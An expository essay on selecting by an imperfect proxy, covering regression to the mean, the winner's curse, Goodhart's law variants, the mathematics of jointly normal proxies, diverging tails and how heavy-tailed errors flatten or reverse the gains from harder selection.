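# Regression to the mean, diverging tails and when optimizing a proxy still pays

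## What does it mean to select on a proxy, and why does the winner disappoint?

A proxy is a measurement that stands in for something a selector cares about but cannot observe directly. Employers use test scores because they cannot see ability, and oil companies base their bids for drilling rights on geologists' estimates because nobody can see the oil. When the proxy is imperfect, the options that score highest on it usually turn out worse than their scores suggested. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, economists who study auctions call it the winner's curse, and people who write about badly chosen targets call it regressional Goodhart.

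Suppose 1,000 people apply for one job and the employer ranks them by a test. Each score is the applicant's ability plus that day's luck. Ability averages 50 points and luck averages zero. Both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10 points, which means that about two-thirds of values lie within 10 points of the average. The top score will typically be around 96, which is 46 points above average.

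Ability alone could supply the extra 46 points, but that would take an applicant 4.6 standard deviations above average, and only about one person in 950,000 is that able and also has at least average luck. By comparison, about one in 8,700 has at least 23 extra points of both ability and luck. So the top scorer was almost certainly both able and lucky. Since ability and luck vary equally here, the best guess is that each contributed 23 points, which puts the applicant's ability at about 73. If the same person takes an equivalent test next week, their ability will be the same but their luck will be drawn again, so the expected score is 73, and an employer counting on a 96 will be disappointed.

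To generalize the example, call the proxy U, the true value V and the error X, so that U = V + X. In the example, V and X are independent, which means that knowing an applicant's ability doesn't help predict their luck. U and V are correlated. Correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the points on a graph fall exactly on a rising straight line and 0 means that they show no straight-line trend. Here it is about 0.71, which would make the test very good by the standards of most hiring.

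The test is also unbiased in the ordinary sense, since X averages zero across all 1,000 applicants, but X averages above zero among the high scorers. At any one level of ability, luckier applicants are more likely to clear a given mark, so those who clear it are luckier on average than the whole pool. This requires luck to be independent of ability, but neither has to follow a bell curve. The same reasoning explains why selection helps as well as why it disappoints. At any one level of luck, abler applicants are more likely to clear the mark, so those who clear it are also abler on average than the pool.

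Selection on a proxy is usually modeled in one of two ways. A threshold rule accepts every candidate whose proxy is above some cutoff. With a pass mark of 70, about 79 of the 1,000 applicants get through, and they average 76 on the test and 63 in ability. A best-of-n rule draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy. The best of ten applicants averages a score of 72 and an ability of 61, while the best of a thousand has the score of 96 and ability of 73 already described. Raising the cutoff or n increases the selection pressure, which is how extreme a score has to be to get accepted. In this example, more pressure raises the ability of those selected and also widens the gap between their ability and their score.

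### Galton's tall parents

In 1886, Francis Galton's *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* compared the heights of 928 adult children with those of their 205 pairs of parents. Galton multiplied the women's heights by 1.08 to put them on the men's scale, then averaged each couple's heights into a single "mid-parent" height. Tall parents had tall children, but on average the children were only two-thirds as far from the population's typical height of 68¼ inches as their parents were. A couple three inches above it could expect children two inches above it. Galton had already found the same pattern, more strongly, in sweet peas. He had posted seeds of seven sizes to friends around Britain, who grew them and sent back the crop. Each extra unit of diameter in the parent seed added only about a third of a unit to the diameter of the offspring.

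Galton explained regression by heredity. He argued that a child inherits from remote ancestors as well as from its parents, and that the remote ancestors, being numerous enough to average out as ordinary, dilute the parents' contribution. Krashniak and Lamm (2021) argue in *Francis Galton's regression towards mediocrity and the stability of types* that he never gave up the idea of an inheritance process that drew offspring back to the type, contrary to the usual history, in which he later replaced it with a purely statistical explanation. They say the statistical explanation arrived only in the early 1900s, during a dispute among biologists in which one side credited Galton with it.

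His own table already contained a difficulty for any such process. Start from the children instead, and the parents regress too: the parents of a man three inches above average were themselves only about one inch above it. Nothing in inheritance runs from child to parent. What does the work, as Galton himself noticed, is that people of middling height are so numerous that an exceptional man is more often the somewhat unusual son of ordinary parents than the typical son of exceptional ones. (The fraction falls from two-thirds to one-third in this direction because a mid-parent is an average of two people, and averaging two unrelated heights halves their variance, the square of the standard deviation.)

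The statistician Stephen Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, calls this a point "not about genetics but about statistics" and illustrates it with a simulation. He generated two blood pressure readings for each of 1,000 imaginary people who received no treatment in between. The average was close to 90 both times and the spread barely changed. At the first reading, 285 people were above 95, a common cutoff for high blood pressure. If a doctor measures only those 285 again, their average falls by more than two points, and it looks as though something has made them better. The doctor doesn't see the people whose pressure was normal the first time and high the second, whose readings would correct that impression. The apparent improvement comes entirely from the choice of whom to measure again.

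### The winner's curse

Auctions produce the same effect. In the 1950s and 1960s oil companies bid against one another for the right to drill in the Gulf of Mexico, and engineers at one of them, Atlantic Richfield, noticed that the tracts they won tended to hold less oil than they had expected. As Thaler and Imas (2025) describe in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?*, the engineers realized that a company's winning bids are not a random sample of the bids it submits. The company wins where its own geologists were unusually optimistic.

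*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) distinguishes two versions of the curse. In the harsher version, the winner pays more than the tract is worth and loses money. In the milder one, the tract is worth less than the winner's expert estimated, though the winner may still make a profit. This milder version is the shortfall between U and V. A careful bidder can allow for it by bidding lower, so whether real bidders are disappointed is an empirical question.

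The winner of an auction can overpay even when the bidders' estimates are too low on average. In 48 classroom auctions that Thaler reports, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson sold business students jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8. The students' guesses averaged $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

The evidence from the oil leases is more mixed. One team examined 1,223 Gulf leases issued between 1954 and 1969 and found an average loss of about $192,000 per lease, with 62% of the leases dry. A second team, using a different discount rate and different oil prices, found that the firms would have made money even if oil prices had stayed flat in real terms. It also calculated that 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by scaling down all their bids. The milder curse is therefore fairly well supported, but the harsher one is doubtful.

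In an auction, unlike in the job test, V is the same for every bidder, because they are all estimating the oil in the same tract. Their estimates differ only because of error, so picking the highest one finds no extra oil. The job applicants did differ in ability, and picking the highest score found some of that extra ability. Regression to the mean is therefore total in the auction and partial in the job test. How much a selector gains depends on how much of the variation in U is variation in V.

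### Goodhart's law

In 1975, writing about monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart proposed that any pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Both wordings cover several different failures, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts into four kinds.

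- Regressional: choosing a high proxy also means choosing a high error, as with the job applicants.
- Extremal: selection reaches a region where the old relationship between proxy and true value no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit.
- Causal: someone acts on the proxy in a way that does not carry through to the true value, like a teacher who raises grades by editing the grade book.
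- Adversarial: other people with aims of their own exploit the proxy, as in the (possibly legendary) story of colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras.

Goodhart's own later work is closest to the last of these. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model people who pay a cost to manipulate the information that a prediction algorithm uses to judge them. In the regressional case, the test stays the same and the applicants do not cheat, but the top score is still too high. A result about regressional Goodhart therefore covers only the mildest of the four kinds and gives no protection against the other three.

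Manheim and Garrabrant write that the regressional effect "cannot be avoided", since any inexact measure will diverge from the goal among extreme scorers. This is right for a proxy that equals true value plus independent noise, but it combines two different losses. The first is overestimation, because the employer believes the winner's ability is 96 when it is 73. An employer who knows how noisy the test is can correct that estimate by marking the scores down. The second loss is a worse choice. The most able of the 1,000 applicants has an ability of about 82, and that person probably doesn't have the top score. Marking every score down by the same fraction doesn't change the ranking, so the employer still hires the person with an ability of 73 and would need a better test to choose better.

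Galton warned his readers not to exaggerate the second loss. He wrote that nothing in his law contradicted the view that gifted couples are much likelier than mediocre ones to have gifted children. Kwa and Thomas (2023) make the modern version of this point in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* If U and V are jointly normal and positively correlated, each further unit of the proxy U that a selector demands raises V by the same amount on average. Stronger selection on U therefore keeps raising V, though by less than selecting on V directly would.

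They raise this view to question it, and their main doubt is about tails, the far ends of a distribution. In a light-tailed distribution such as the normal, values become rare very quickly as they get larger. Fewer than one in a hundred of the cases that are at least four standard deviations above a normal distribution's average are also at least five above it. Adult heights behave roughly like this, and nobody is twice as tall as the tallest person you have met. In a heavy-tailed distribution such as wealth, large values thin out much more slowly, and for almost any rich person there is somebody several times richer.

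The difference determines how an extreme score comes about. When ability and luck are both light-tailed, as in the normal distribution, a huge amount of either is so improbable that a very high total most likely comes from a good deal of each. But if luck includes clerical errors, most of them tiny but a few enormous, with no limit on their size, the top score in a big enough pool of applicants will belong to someone of ordinary ability whose paper was badly mis-added. Enlarging the pool will mostly turn up bigger mistakes. Kwa and Thomas also doubt that error is independent of true value in practice, because ambitious plans are likely to be both more consequential and harder to evaluate.

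This reassurance holds only under conditions that real selectors may not meet. The claim to test is that regressional loss makes selection on a proxy less efficient but does not defeat it. The winner's true value falls short of its score, but selecting harder on the score still raises the expected true value.

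## How much true value does hard selection deliver when everything is normally distributed?

When the proxy U and true value V are jointly normal and positively correlated, the claim has a short proof, which also gives the expected gain in true value for each extra unit of proxy. "Jointly normal" means that every weighted sum of U and V follows a bell curve. This holds whenever V and X are each normal and independent of each other, as ability and luck were in the job test.

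### The straight line

Measure U and V from their averages, so that zero stands for an average option. Write E[V | U = t] for the average true value among options whose proxy score is exactly t. The covariance of U and V, written Cov(U,V), is the average of U times V across all the options, and it is positive when high scores tend to accompany high values. The result is:

E[V | U = t] = t × Cov(U,V) / Var(U)

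A footnote in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* sketches a quick way to derive this fraction, b. Subtracting b times an option's score U from its true value V leaves a remainder R = V − bU. The covariance of R with U is Cov(U,V) − b Var(U), which is zero because b = Cov(U,V)/Var(U). Since R and U are jointly normal and uncorrelated, they are independent. R therefore averages zero at every score, so the average of V at score t is bt.

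The argument uses normality only to get from "uncorrelated" to "independent", but it fails without normality. It isn't enough for U and V each to be normal. Suppose V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy equals V when V is between −3 and 3 but equals −V outside that range. The proxy is then normal too, because flipping the sign of both tails leaves a symmetrical curve unchanged, and its correlation with V is about 0.94. Yet every option that scores above 3 has a true value below −3, so a cutoff above 3 would select the worst options in the pool.

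Real selection rules accept a range of scores. If V averages bt at each score t, then the average true value of the accepted options is b times their average score. Raising the threshold, or using a larger n in best-of-n selection, raises that average score. If b is positive, expected true value rises too, which proves the claim in this setting.

When the error is independent of the true value, Cov(U,V) is simply Var(V), and Var(U) is Var(V) + Var(X). The fraction b becomes

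Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

and goes by the name of the shrinkage factor, because it is the share of an above-average score that a selector should believe. In the job test both variances were 100, so the factor was one half. In the oil auction Var(V) was zero, and so was the factor. If normal errors are correlated with true value, the relationship is still a straight line, but with a different slope.

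Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove the same formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which studies language models that learn from an imperfect automatic scorer. In their interpretation, selection pressure goes partly into finding true value and partly into finding error, in proportion to their variances. They also show that the error X doesn't have to be normal. If V is normal and X always stays within a narrow band, the formula is a close approximation at any given score, and the approximation improves as the band narrows.

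The remainder R has the same bell curve at every score, so raising the score by one unit moves the whole range of likely true values up by b without widening it. Harder selection therefore improves the bad outcomes by as much as the good ones. If the proxy's correlation with true value is 0.5, an option that scores 1.54 standard deviations above average has about a 19% chance of being worse than average in true value. That chance falls to about 3% at a score of 3.24 and about one in 400 at 4.86.

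### Why the long axis gives the wrong answer

A scatter plot makes the formula easier to believe. If we plot each option as a point, with its proxy score on the horizontal axis and its true value on the vertical axis, jointly normal points form an oval cloud that is densest in the middle. The lines of equal density are ellipses with the same center and tilt. The average true value at a high score lies below the long axis of these ellipses, though it's easy to expect it on that axis because the eye follows it.

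The options with a given score t all lie on one vertical line. Their average true value is at the densest point on that line, since a bell curve peaks at its average. Density falls from each ellipse to the next one out, so the densest point is on the innermost ellipse the vertical line reaches, which it just touches at the ellipse's rightmost point. The averages for different scores therefore lie on a line through the rightmost points of the ellipses, which statisticians call the regression line of V on U. For any imperfect proxy, these points lie below the long axis.

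Geometrically, the shear slides each vertical slice of the cloud down by b times its score, which turns the tilted ellipses into upright ones and centers every slice at height zero. Sliding the slices back up puts their centers on a straight line of slope b.

The difference between the two lines is clearest when both variables are measured in their own standard deviations. The long axis then always rises at 45 degrees, however weak the positive correlation. Using it to predict true value means expecting an option three standard deviations above average on the proxy to be three above average in true value. The regression line is shallower. Friendly, Monette and Fox (2013), in *Elliptical Insights*, point out that an ellipse reaching one standard deviation to the right of center has its rightmost point at a height of r standard deviations, where r is the correlation. In these units, the formula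 gives an option that scores s standard deviations above average on the proxy an expected true value r × s standard deviations above average.

The long axis minimizes the squared perpendicular distances from the points to the line, so it treats the two variables alike. Dragović and Gajić (2022), in *Orthogonal and Linear Regressions and Pencils of Confocal Quadrics*, explain that this method suits problems in which both variables contain error and the researcher wants to find the underlying relationship. A selector, however, knows the score exactly and is uncertain only about the true value, so the vertical distances are the ones that matter.

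Galton found this geometry in his table of heights, as he describes in an account that Dragović and Gajić reprint. He smoothed the table by adding neighboring cells, then noticed that the lines through equal entries were concentric ellipses. The horizontal tangents touched the ellipses at points along one straight line, and the vertical tangents at points along another. The slopes of these two lines matched the two-thirds and one-third he had already worked out by a different method. He then removed every mention of heredity from the problem and gave it to a Cambridge mathematician, whose calculation changed the one-third only to 0.34.

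You can also calculate the correlation from Galton's two fractions. One is Cov(U,V)/Var(U) and the other is Cov(U,V)/Var(V), so their product is r². Two-thirds times one-third is two-ninths, which makes r about 0.47. Friendly and colleagues get 0.46 directly from his table.

### The best of ten, a thousand and a million

The expected true value from a best-of-n rule is r times the expected score of the best of n candidates. That score has no simple exact formula, but there are good tables and approximations. The online reference *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists 1.54 standard deviations for ten candidates and 2.51 for a hundred. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which works for n from 2 to 100 million and yields 3.24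 for a thousand candidates. *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) gives 4.86 for a million.

The table shows how much true value these scores deliver when the proxy's correlation with true value is 0.5 and when it is 0.9. All figures are in standard deviations above average, and I rounded them only after multiplying.

| Candidates | Winner's proxy score | Expected true value, r = 0.5 | Expected true value, r = 0.9 |
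|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 2.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 4.38 |

The proxy column also shows the result of selecting on true value directly, because V is normal too and its best of n is the same number of standard deviations above the mean. Selecting on the weaker proxy therefore yields half as much true value as selecting on V itself, and selecting on the stronger one yields nine-tenths as much, whatever the size of the pool.

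Larger pools bring diminishing returns. With r = 0.5, going from ten candidates to a hundred adds 0.48 standard deviations of true value, but beyond a thousand each further tenfold increase adds only about 0.27. Selection on V itself slows down in the same way, so the imperfect proxy isn't the cause. Extreme values of a normal variable are so rare that even the best of ten billion candidates would be only about 6.45 standard deviations above average.

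Textbooks often approximate the expected maximum by √(2 ln n), which makes its slow growth easy to see. DasGupta and colleagues advise against using this formula to calculate actual values. At a million candidates it gives 5.26, while the correct figure is 4.86, and the two converge very slowly as n increases.

Because searching more candidates brings diminishing returns, the loss from an imperfect proxy is much larger when measured in candidates than in standard deviations. With r = 0.5, the candidate with the highest proxy score out of a million has an expected true value 2.43 standard deviations above the mean. Selecting directly on true value would achieve the same with only about 81 candidates. With r = 0.9, matching the proxy's result would take roughly 100,000. The weaker proxy still delivers half the attainable improvement, but almost all of the search goes into finding candidates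 with lucky proxy scores.

### Four things that "bounded loss" can mean

Whether the loss from selecting on a proxy is bounded depends on what the loss is measured against. For example, in a noisier version of the job test, ability still averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, but the standard deviation of luck is now 17.3. Scores then have a standard deviation of 20, and their correlation with ability is 0.5.

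| Applicants | Winner's score | Winner's expected ability | Ability of the ablest applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.8 | 57.7 | 65.4 |
| 1,000 | 114.8 | 66.2 | 82.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 147.3 | 74.3 | 98.6 |

The winner's ability is half as many standard deviations above average as their score, but a quarter as many points, because a standard deviation of score is twice as large as one of ability. With independent error, the shrinkage factor in points is always the square of the correlation between score and ability.

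If the correlation r is positive, selecting the top scorer gives a better expected result than choosing at random. A random applicant has an expected ability of 50, and the winner's expected ability is higher than that for every pool of two or more, although an individual winner can still turn out below average. If r is zero, selection has no effect on expected ability, and if r is negative, harder selection lowers it without limit. Selectors can therefore rely on this gain only as far as they have good grounds for believing that r is positive.

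**Each extra point of score** raises expected ability by a quarter of a point, whether the score is 60 or 160. Under this model, a selector should therefore always prefer a higher score to a lower one, although extra points become harder to find as the pool grows.

**The gap between the score and the value delivered** grows without limit as the number of candidates increases. It is 23 points for the best of ten, 49 for the best of a thousand and 73 for the best of a million, and it is always three-quarters of the distance between the winner's score and the average. An employer can correct this overestimate by marking scores down, using the shrinkage factor to calculate by how much.

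**The gap between the value delivered and the best value available** also grows without bound. The best value available is what an employer would get by seeing ability directly and hiring the most able applicant. The gap is (1 − r) times the selection pressure, in standard deviations of true value. For the noisy test, it is 16 points with a thousand applicants and 24 with a million.

This shortfall grows slowly because selection pressure grows slowly. A thousandfold increase in applicants made the shortfall only one and a half times as large, and with ten billion applicants it would still be about 32 points. The employer always gets half of the attainable improvement, however many people apply.

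Increasing a hiring test's correlation with ability from 0.5 to 0.6 would help a firm with a thousand applicants about as much as making the pool nearly twelve times larger.

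## If the best scorer is rarely the best, why does harder selection still help?

An employer who hires the top scorer out of 1,000 applicants probably misses the most able one. Almost every imperfect measure has this problem, but selecting for higher scores can still help. Gregory Lewis's *Why the tails come apart* (2014) explains why the top of one list so rarely matches the top of another. Lewis wrote it for people looking for the best charity or career, who care mostly about the top of the list.

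Lewis's examples come from sport and income. The average NBA player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, but many thousands of taller American men don't play in the league. The tennis players with the fastest recorded serves weren't the best players of their time. Lewis estimates that the very highest earners are three or four standard deviations above average in cognitive ability, which is much less extreme than their wealth.

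The tails may diverge because too much of a useful trait does harm. A very tall player may lose agility, and a tennis player who works only on the serve may neglect everything else. Lewis expects such trade-offs to be common, but the tails diverge for nearly every pair of correlated measures, and he doubts that trade-offs explain every case.

The elliptical shape of a scatter plot can explain why the best scorer is rarely the best, even without a trade-off between the proxy and true value. The ellipse's rightmost point, where the proxy is highest, lies below its topmost point, where true value is highest. Once there are enough options to fill out the ellipse, the option with the highest proxy score usually won't be the one with the highest true value. A stronger correlation makes the ellipse narrower, so it takes more options for this to happen.

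### Ten people at +4 and five hundred at +3

Lewis also gives a model in which wealth depends only on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent, normally distributed and equally important. If ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, about 500 will be three above. Both groups are average in conscientiousness, but the larger one is much more likely to include someone exceptionally conscientious.

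The most conscientious of the ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, which added to 4 for intelligence gives a total of 5.5. The most conscientious of the 500 will be about 3.0 above, for a total of 6.0. So the richest person probably comes from the less intelligent group. But the small group has the higher average total, 4 compared with 3. If you know only people's intelligence, someone from the ten is therefore the better bet, and would be richer than a random member of the 500 about three times in four.

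A reader of the essay made the same comparison for basketball. He estimated that the best ten players among the 1,000 tallest young American adults would be about as good as the best ten among the next 100,000. The second pool is a hundred times larger but about four inches shorter on average.

Lewis concludes that some other charity is probably better than the one with the highest estimate, but nobody knows which, so "your best bet remains your estimate". He recommends less confidence, and tentatively suggests that donors should spread their money sooner as the top charity's returns diminish. Regression to the mean supports that suggestion, because the true gap between the first and second charities is probably smaller than the estimated gap, so a smaller fall in returns will close it.

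The essay confuses the correlation r with its square, R-squared, which is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. If you list everybody's scores on two measures, subtract the averages, and treat each list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per person, the cosine of the angle between the arrows is r. Lewis equates this cosine with R-squared, so he writes that with an R-squared of 0.5, somebody at +4 standard deviations on the predictor can expect to be at +2 on the outcome. That drop requires an r of 0.5, which is an R-squared of 0.25. An R-squared of 0.5 means an r of about 0.71 and an expected outcome of +2.83. About one person in 44 scores +2 or higher, and about one in 430 scores +2.83 or higher, so the error makes good predictors look much worse than they are.

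### Ranks come apart while levels rise

Harder selection raises the top scorer's expected true value, even though it makes the top scorer less likely to be the best candidate. A candidate who comes close to the best doesn't count as the best, but can still have a high true value. The table shows both effects for a jointly normal proxy and true value with a correlation of 0.5. Average true value is in standard deviations above the mean.

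| Accepted on the proxy | Share of them in the same top fraction on true value | Share expected from luck alone | Average true value | Correlation among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 32% | 10% | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| Top 1% | 13% | 1% | 1.33 | 0.18 |
| Top 0.1% | 5.4% | 0.1% | 1.68 | 0.15 |
| Top one in a million | 0.45% | 0.0001% | 2.47 | 0.11 |

The overlap in the second column keeps falling because the gap that candidates have to make up grows as the cutoff gets stricter. An option that just makes the one-in-a-million cutoff is 4.75 standard deviations above average on the proxy, so its expected true value is 2.38. To be one in a million on true value too, it needs another 2.38 from everything the proxy doesn't capture. That part has a standard deviation of 0.87 at every proxy score, so the option's true value would have to be 2.7 of these smaller standard deviations above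 its expected value. An option at the top-10% cutoff would need to be only 0.74 of them above.

Statisticians call this tail independence, or asymptotic independence. *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II* (de Carvalho and Ramos, 2012) defines it to mean that the chance of one variable exceeding a high cutoff, given that the other has exceeded it, falls to zero as the cutoff rises. *Bivariate extreme statistics, I* (Sibuya, 1960) showed that this holds for jointly normal variables whenever their correlation is below 1, so even at a correlation of 0.99 the chance falls to zero, though more slowly than at lower correlations.

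Despite the name, the proxy remains informative at the extremes. As de Carvalho and Ramos explain, a limit of zero covers very different cases, including some in which the variables remain strongly related at high levels. They describe a second measure that separates these cases, and for jointly normal variables it equals the ordinary correlation, r. If a selector accepts the top fraction q, this measure implies that the overlap shrinks roughly like q raised to the power (1 − r)/(1 + r). With r = 0.5 that power is one-third, so accepting a thousandth as many options cuts the overlap only about tenfold, compared with a thousandfold for unrelated measures. In the table, the overlap is three times what chance would give at the top 10% and about 4,500 times at one in a million.

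The same distinction matters for best-of-n selection. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* includes simulations of how often the top candidate on one measure is also the top candidate on the other. For this to happen half the time, the correlation has to be about 0.78 with ten candidates and 0.91 with a hundred. The paper's text describes the chance as approaching 1/n, the chance by pure luck. Both fall toward zero as n grows, but the paper's own simulations show that 1/n falls faster. At a correlation of 0.25, the chance is 18% with ten candidates, against 10% by luck, and 11% with twenty, against 5% by luck.

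So height can matter a lot in basketball even though the tallest player isn't the best. In a large enough pool, this would happen even if the correlation between height and skill were 0.9999. A committee that insists on a candidate who ranks first on every trait will also tend to turn away the best candidate overall.

### Why the correlation fades

The last column of the table looks the most damaging, because the correlation is 0.5 across the whole pool but only 0.11 among the top one in a million. It drops because accepted scores bunch together just above the cutoff, and more tightly as the cutoff gets stricter, while the remainder stays as spread out as ever. Most of the differences among accepted options then come from things the proxy doesn't measure. One of Lewis's readers pointed out that this isn't special to the tail, since a narrow vertical strip from the middle of a scatter plot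 looks just as shapeless.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out how fast this happens. Suppose a selector accepts everything that scores more than m above the average. For normal variables with independent error, when m is large:

average true value ≈ m × the shrinkage factor

correlation among accepted options ≈ (1/m) × √[Var(V) × (Var(V) + Var(X)) / Var(X)]

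Doubling a high cutoff therefore roughly doubles the gain in true value and halves the correlation. The first result is stated for cases where true value varies more than error, but it holds without that condition when errors are independent and normal. In the noisier job test, harder selection still raised the ability of those selected, even though luck varied more than ability.

They use the two quantities to define four outcomes of selecting ever harder on a proxy:

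- **No Goodhart:** the proxy stays correlated with true value among accepted options, and expected true value rises to its maximum.
- **Benign:** the correlation falls to zero, but expected true value still rises to its maximum, which for a normal variable means without limit.
- **Weak:** expected true value stays below some level short of its maximum.
- **Strong:** expected true value falls to its minimum.

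The normal case is benign. (Their formal definition of "no Goodhart" asks only for a correlation above zero, which the normal case also satisfies at every finite cutoff. They evidently mean one that doesn't fade away.)

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) introduced the weak and strong versions of the law; the benign category was added later. They judged a proxy mainly by its correlation with true value among the top scorers. They found that with normal errors this correlation goes to zero "extremely slowly", and called the result a very weak Goodhart's law. By their rough guide, a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 is essentially fine down to about the top 12%. A selector who stopped there would get an average true value of 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, while the top scorer among a million candidates would average 4.38. Correlation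 among the accepted options measures how well the proxy can still tell them apart, but a selector deciding whether to raise the cutoff should look at the expected true value.

Correlation among successful people can be even more misleading, because success often depends on both measures. Suppose a college admits students with roughly the same total score in mathematics and English. Those who are stronger in one subject must be weaker in the other, so the correlation on campus will be negative even if it is positive among applicants. Professional athletes are selected in the same way, so we can learn little about how much height helps by comparing heights within the NBA.

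Real data can depart more seriously from the normal model if the average quality of those selected stops rising as selection gets harder. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) studied 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a compulsory test for military service. Ability rose strongly with pay overall, but above €60,000 a year it leveled off at about one standard deviation above average, and the top 1% scored slightly worse than the men just below them in income. A correlation of 0.4 would be enough to produce an average of +1 among the top 1%. The plateau is surprising because, under the normal model, average ability should keep climbing as the income cutoff rises.

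A reply, *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation*, reports the opposite pattern, in which the relationship gets steeper near the top whether earnings are used to predict ability or the reverse. The normal model predicts this steepening when the relationship is plotted against income percentiles, because neighboring percentiles are further apart near the top of a bell curve. Because the two findings conflict, income isn't good evidence for or against the benign case.

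### When people disagree about the goal

In all these examples, we know what we want to measure, and the only difficulty is measuring it. In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2018) applied Lewis's picture to concepts whose meaning is disputed, such as happiness. The happiest countries are Scandinavian if you ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American if you ask how much positive emotion they feel, and African if you ask how meaningful they find their lives.

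Alexander suggests that we learn the word "happy" from easy cases. A millionaire with a loving family is happy and a prisoner in chronic pain isn't, whichever definition you use. Two people can learn slightly different concepts from these cases and still agree on 99.9% of questions. They may not notice the difference until someone asks whether Finland is happier than Costa Rica.

On a scatter plot this looks like noise, but the remedies for noise don't work on it. The job applicants had an ability separate from their scores, so a second test would have averaged out some of the luck. Perfect surveys of life satisfaction and positive emotion would still rank Finland and Costa Rica differently, and somebody would have to decide how much each one counts. Marking scores down doesn't help either, because the shrinkage factor depends on the variance of the true value, and the two people haven't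 agreed on what the true value is.

This kind of disagreement can still be harmless. If two definitions of happiness are jointly normal and positively correlated across the available options, the straight-line result applies to them too, so selecting hard on one also raises the other.

Alexander doubts that moral systems are related in this way. Utilitarian, religious and rule-based moralities all approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor. But he suggests that utilitarianism taken to its extreme might mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality might mean having everyone sing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. From a religious point of view, a universe of drugged rats would be an abomination, not a close second to the ideal. He thinks the San Francisco Bay Area's rail map is a better picture than the ellipse, since several of its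 lines share a track for many stops and then head for opposite ends of the region.

If he's right, rival definitions are positively correlated over ordinary options and negatively correlated over extreme ones, like the artificial proxy that matched true value up to three standard deviations from average and reversed it beyond that. A selector couldn't discover this from ordinary cases, because both definitions fit those equally well and the ellipse and the rail map look the same there.

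One of Alexander's readers proposed scaling the rival definitions so that they roughly agree about ordinary cases, then choosing the option whose lowest score under any of them is highest. This cautious rule would avoid outcomes that score badly under one definition, but it would also pass up some that score very highly under the others. It can't protect against outcomes that are bad under a definition nobody thought to include.

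Alexander adds that the problem arises only for people who, like him, think morality depends on our conception of it. If moral facts exist regardless of what anyone thinks, then there is a true value, rival moral systems are attempts to measure it, and their disagreements are errors. The normal model would still describe those errors poorly if they stay small for familiar choices and become enormous for unfamiliar ones.

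## How quickly must large errors become rare?

The straight-line result assumed normally distributed errors, which are very rarely large. A normal error of ten standard deviations or more should occur about once in 10²³ measurements, but clerical mistakes and broken instruments produce errors that large far more often. To see how much the result depends on large errors being so rare, we can change only how often they occur and keep the error independent of true value, as luck was independent of ability in the job test.

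### One true value and three kinds of error

Suppose V is standard normal, so its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. The error X follows one of three distributions, all symmetrical around zero:

- **Normal, with variance 1.** Each further unit of error is harder to come by than the last.
- **Laplace, with scale 1.** This is two exponential distributions back to back. Adding one unit to the size of an error always makes it about 2.7 times rarer, however large it already was.
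- **Student-t, with 3 degrees of freedom.** This looks like a bell curve in the middle, but its tails are much heavier. Errors around 20 are only about 15 times rarer than errors around 10. A pool that mixes precise measurements with a few very sloppy ones can have errors like this, even if each measurement's own error is normal.

The table shows the expected true value of an option with exactly the score given.

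| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student-t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

With normal error, the expected true value is always half the score. With Laplace error, it rises to 1 and stays there. With Student-t error, it peaks at about 1.01, near a score of 3.3, and then falls toward zero. The three columns nearly agree at a score of 1, so a selector who has seen only ordinary scores would have little evidence of which error distribution applies.

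The errors also differ in variance (1, 2 and 3), but this doesn't bend the curves. Normal error with a variance of 3 would give a straight line with a slope of one-quarter, and a score of 10 would still mean an expected true value of 2.5.

If an option has score t and true value v, its error must be t − v. The distribution of true values at that score is therefore V's bell curve, reweighted by how common an error of t − v is. At the same score, an option with one more unit of true value has one less unit of error, so the shape of this distribution depends on how much more common the smaller error is.

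With normal error, the advantage grows with the score. An error of 4 is about 90 times as common as an error of 5, and an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as common as an error of 10. The likely true value therefore rises without limit as the score rises.

With Laplace error, the advantage is a constant factor of 2.7 throughout the tail. Reweighting a standard bell curve by that factor for each unit of V moves it one unit to the right without changing its shape, so the plateau is at exactly 1. Once a score is high enough that the error must be positive, a higher score gives no more information about V.

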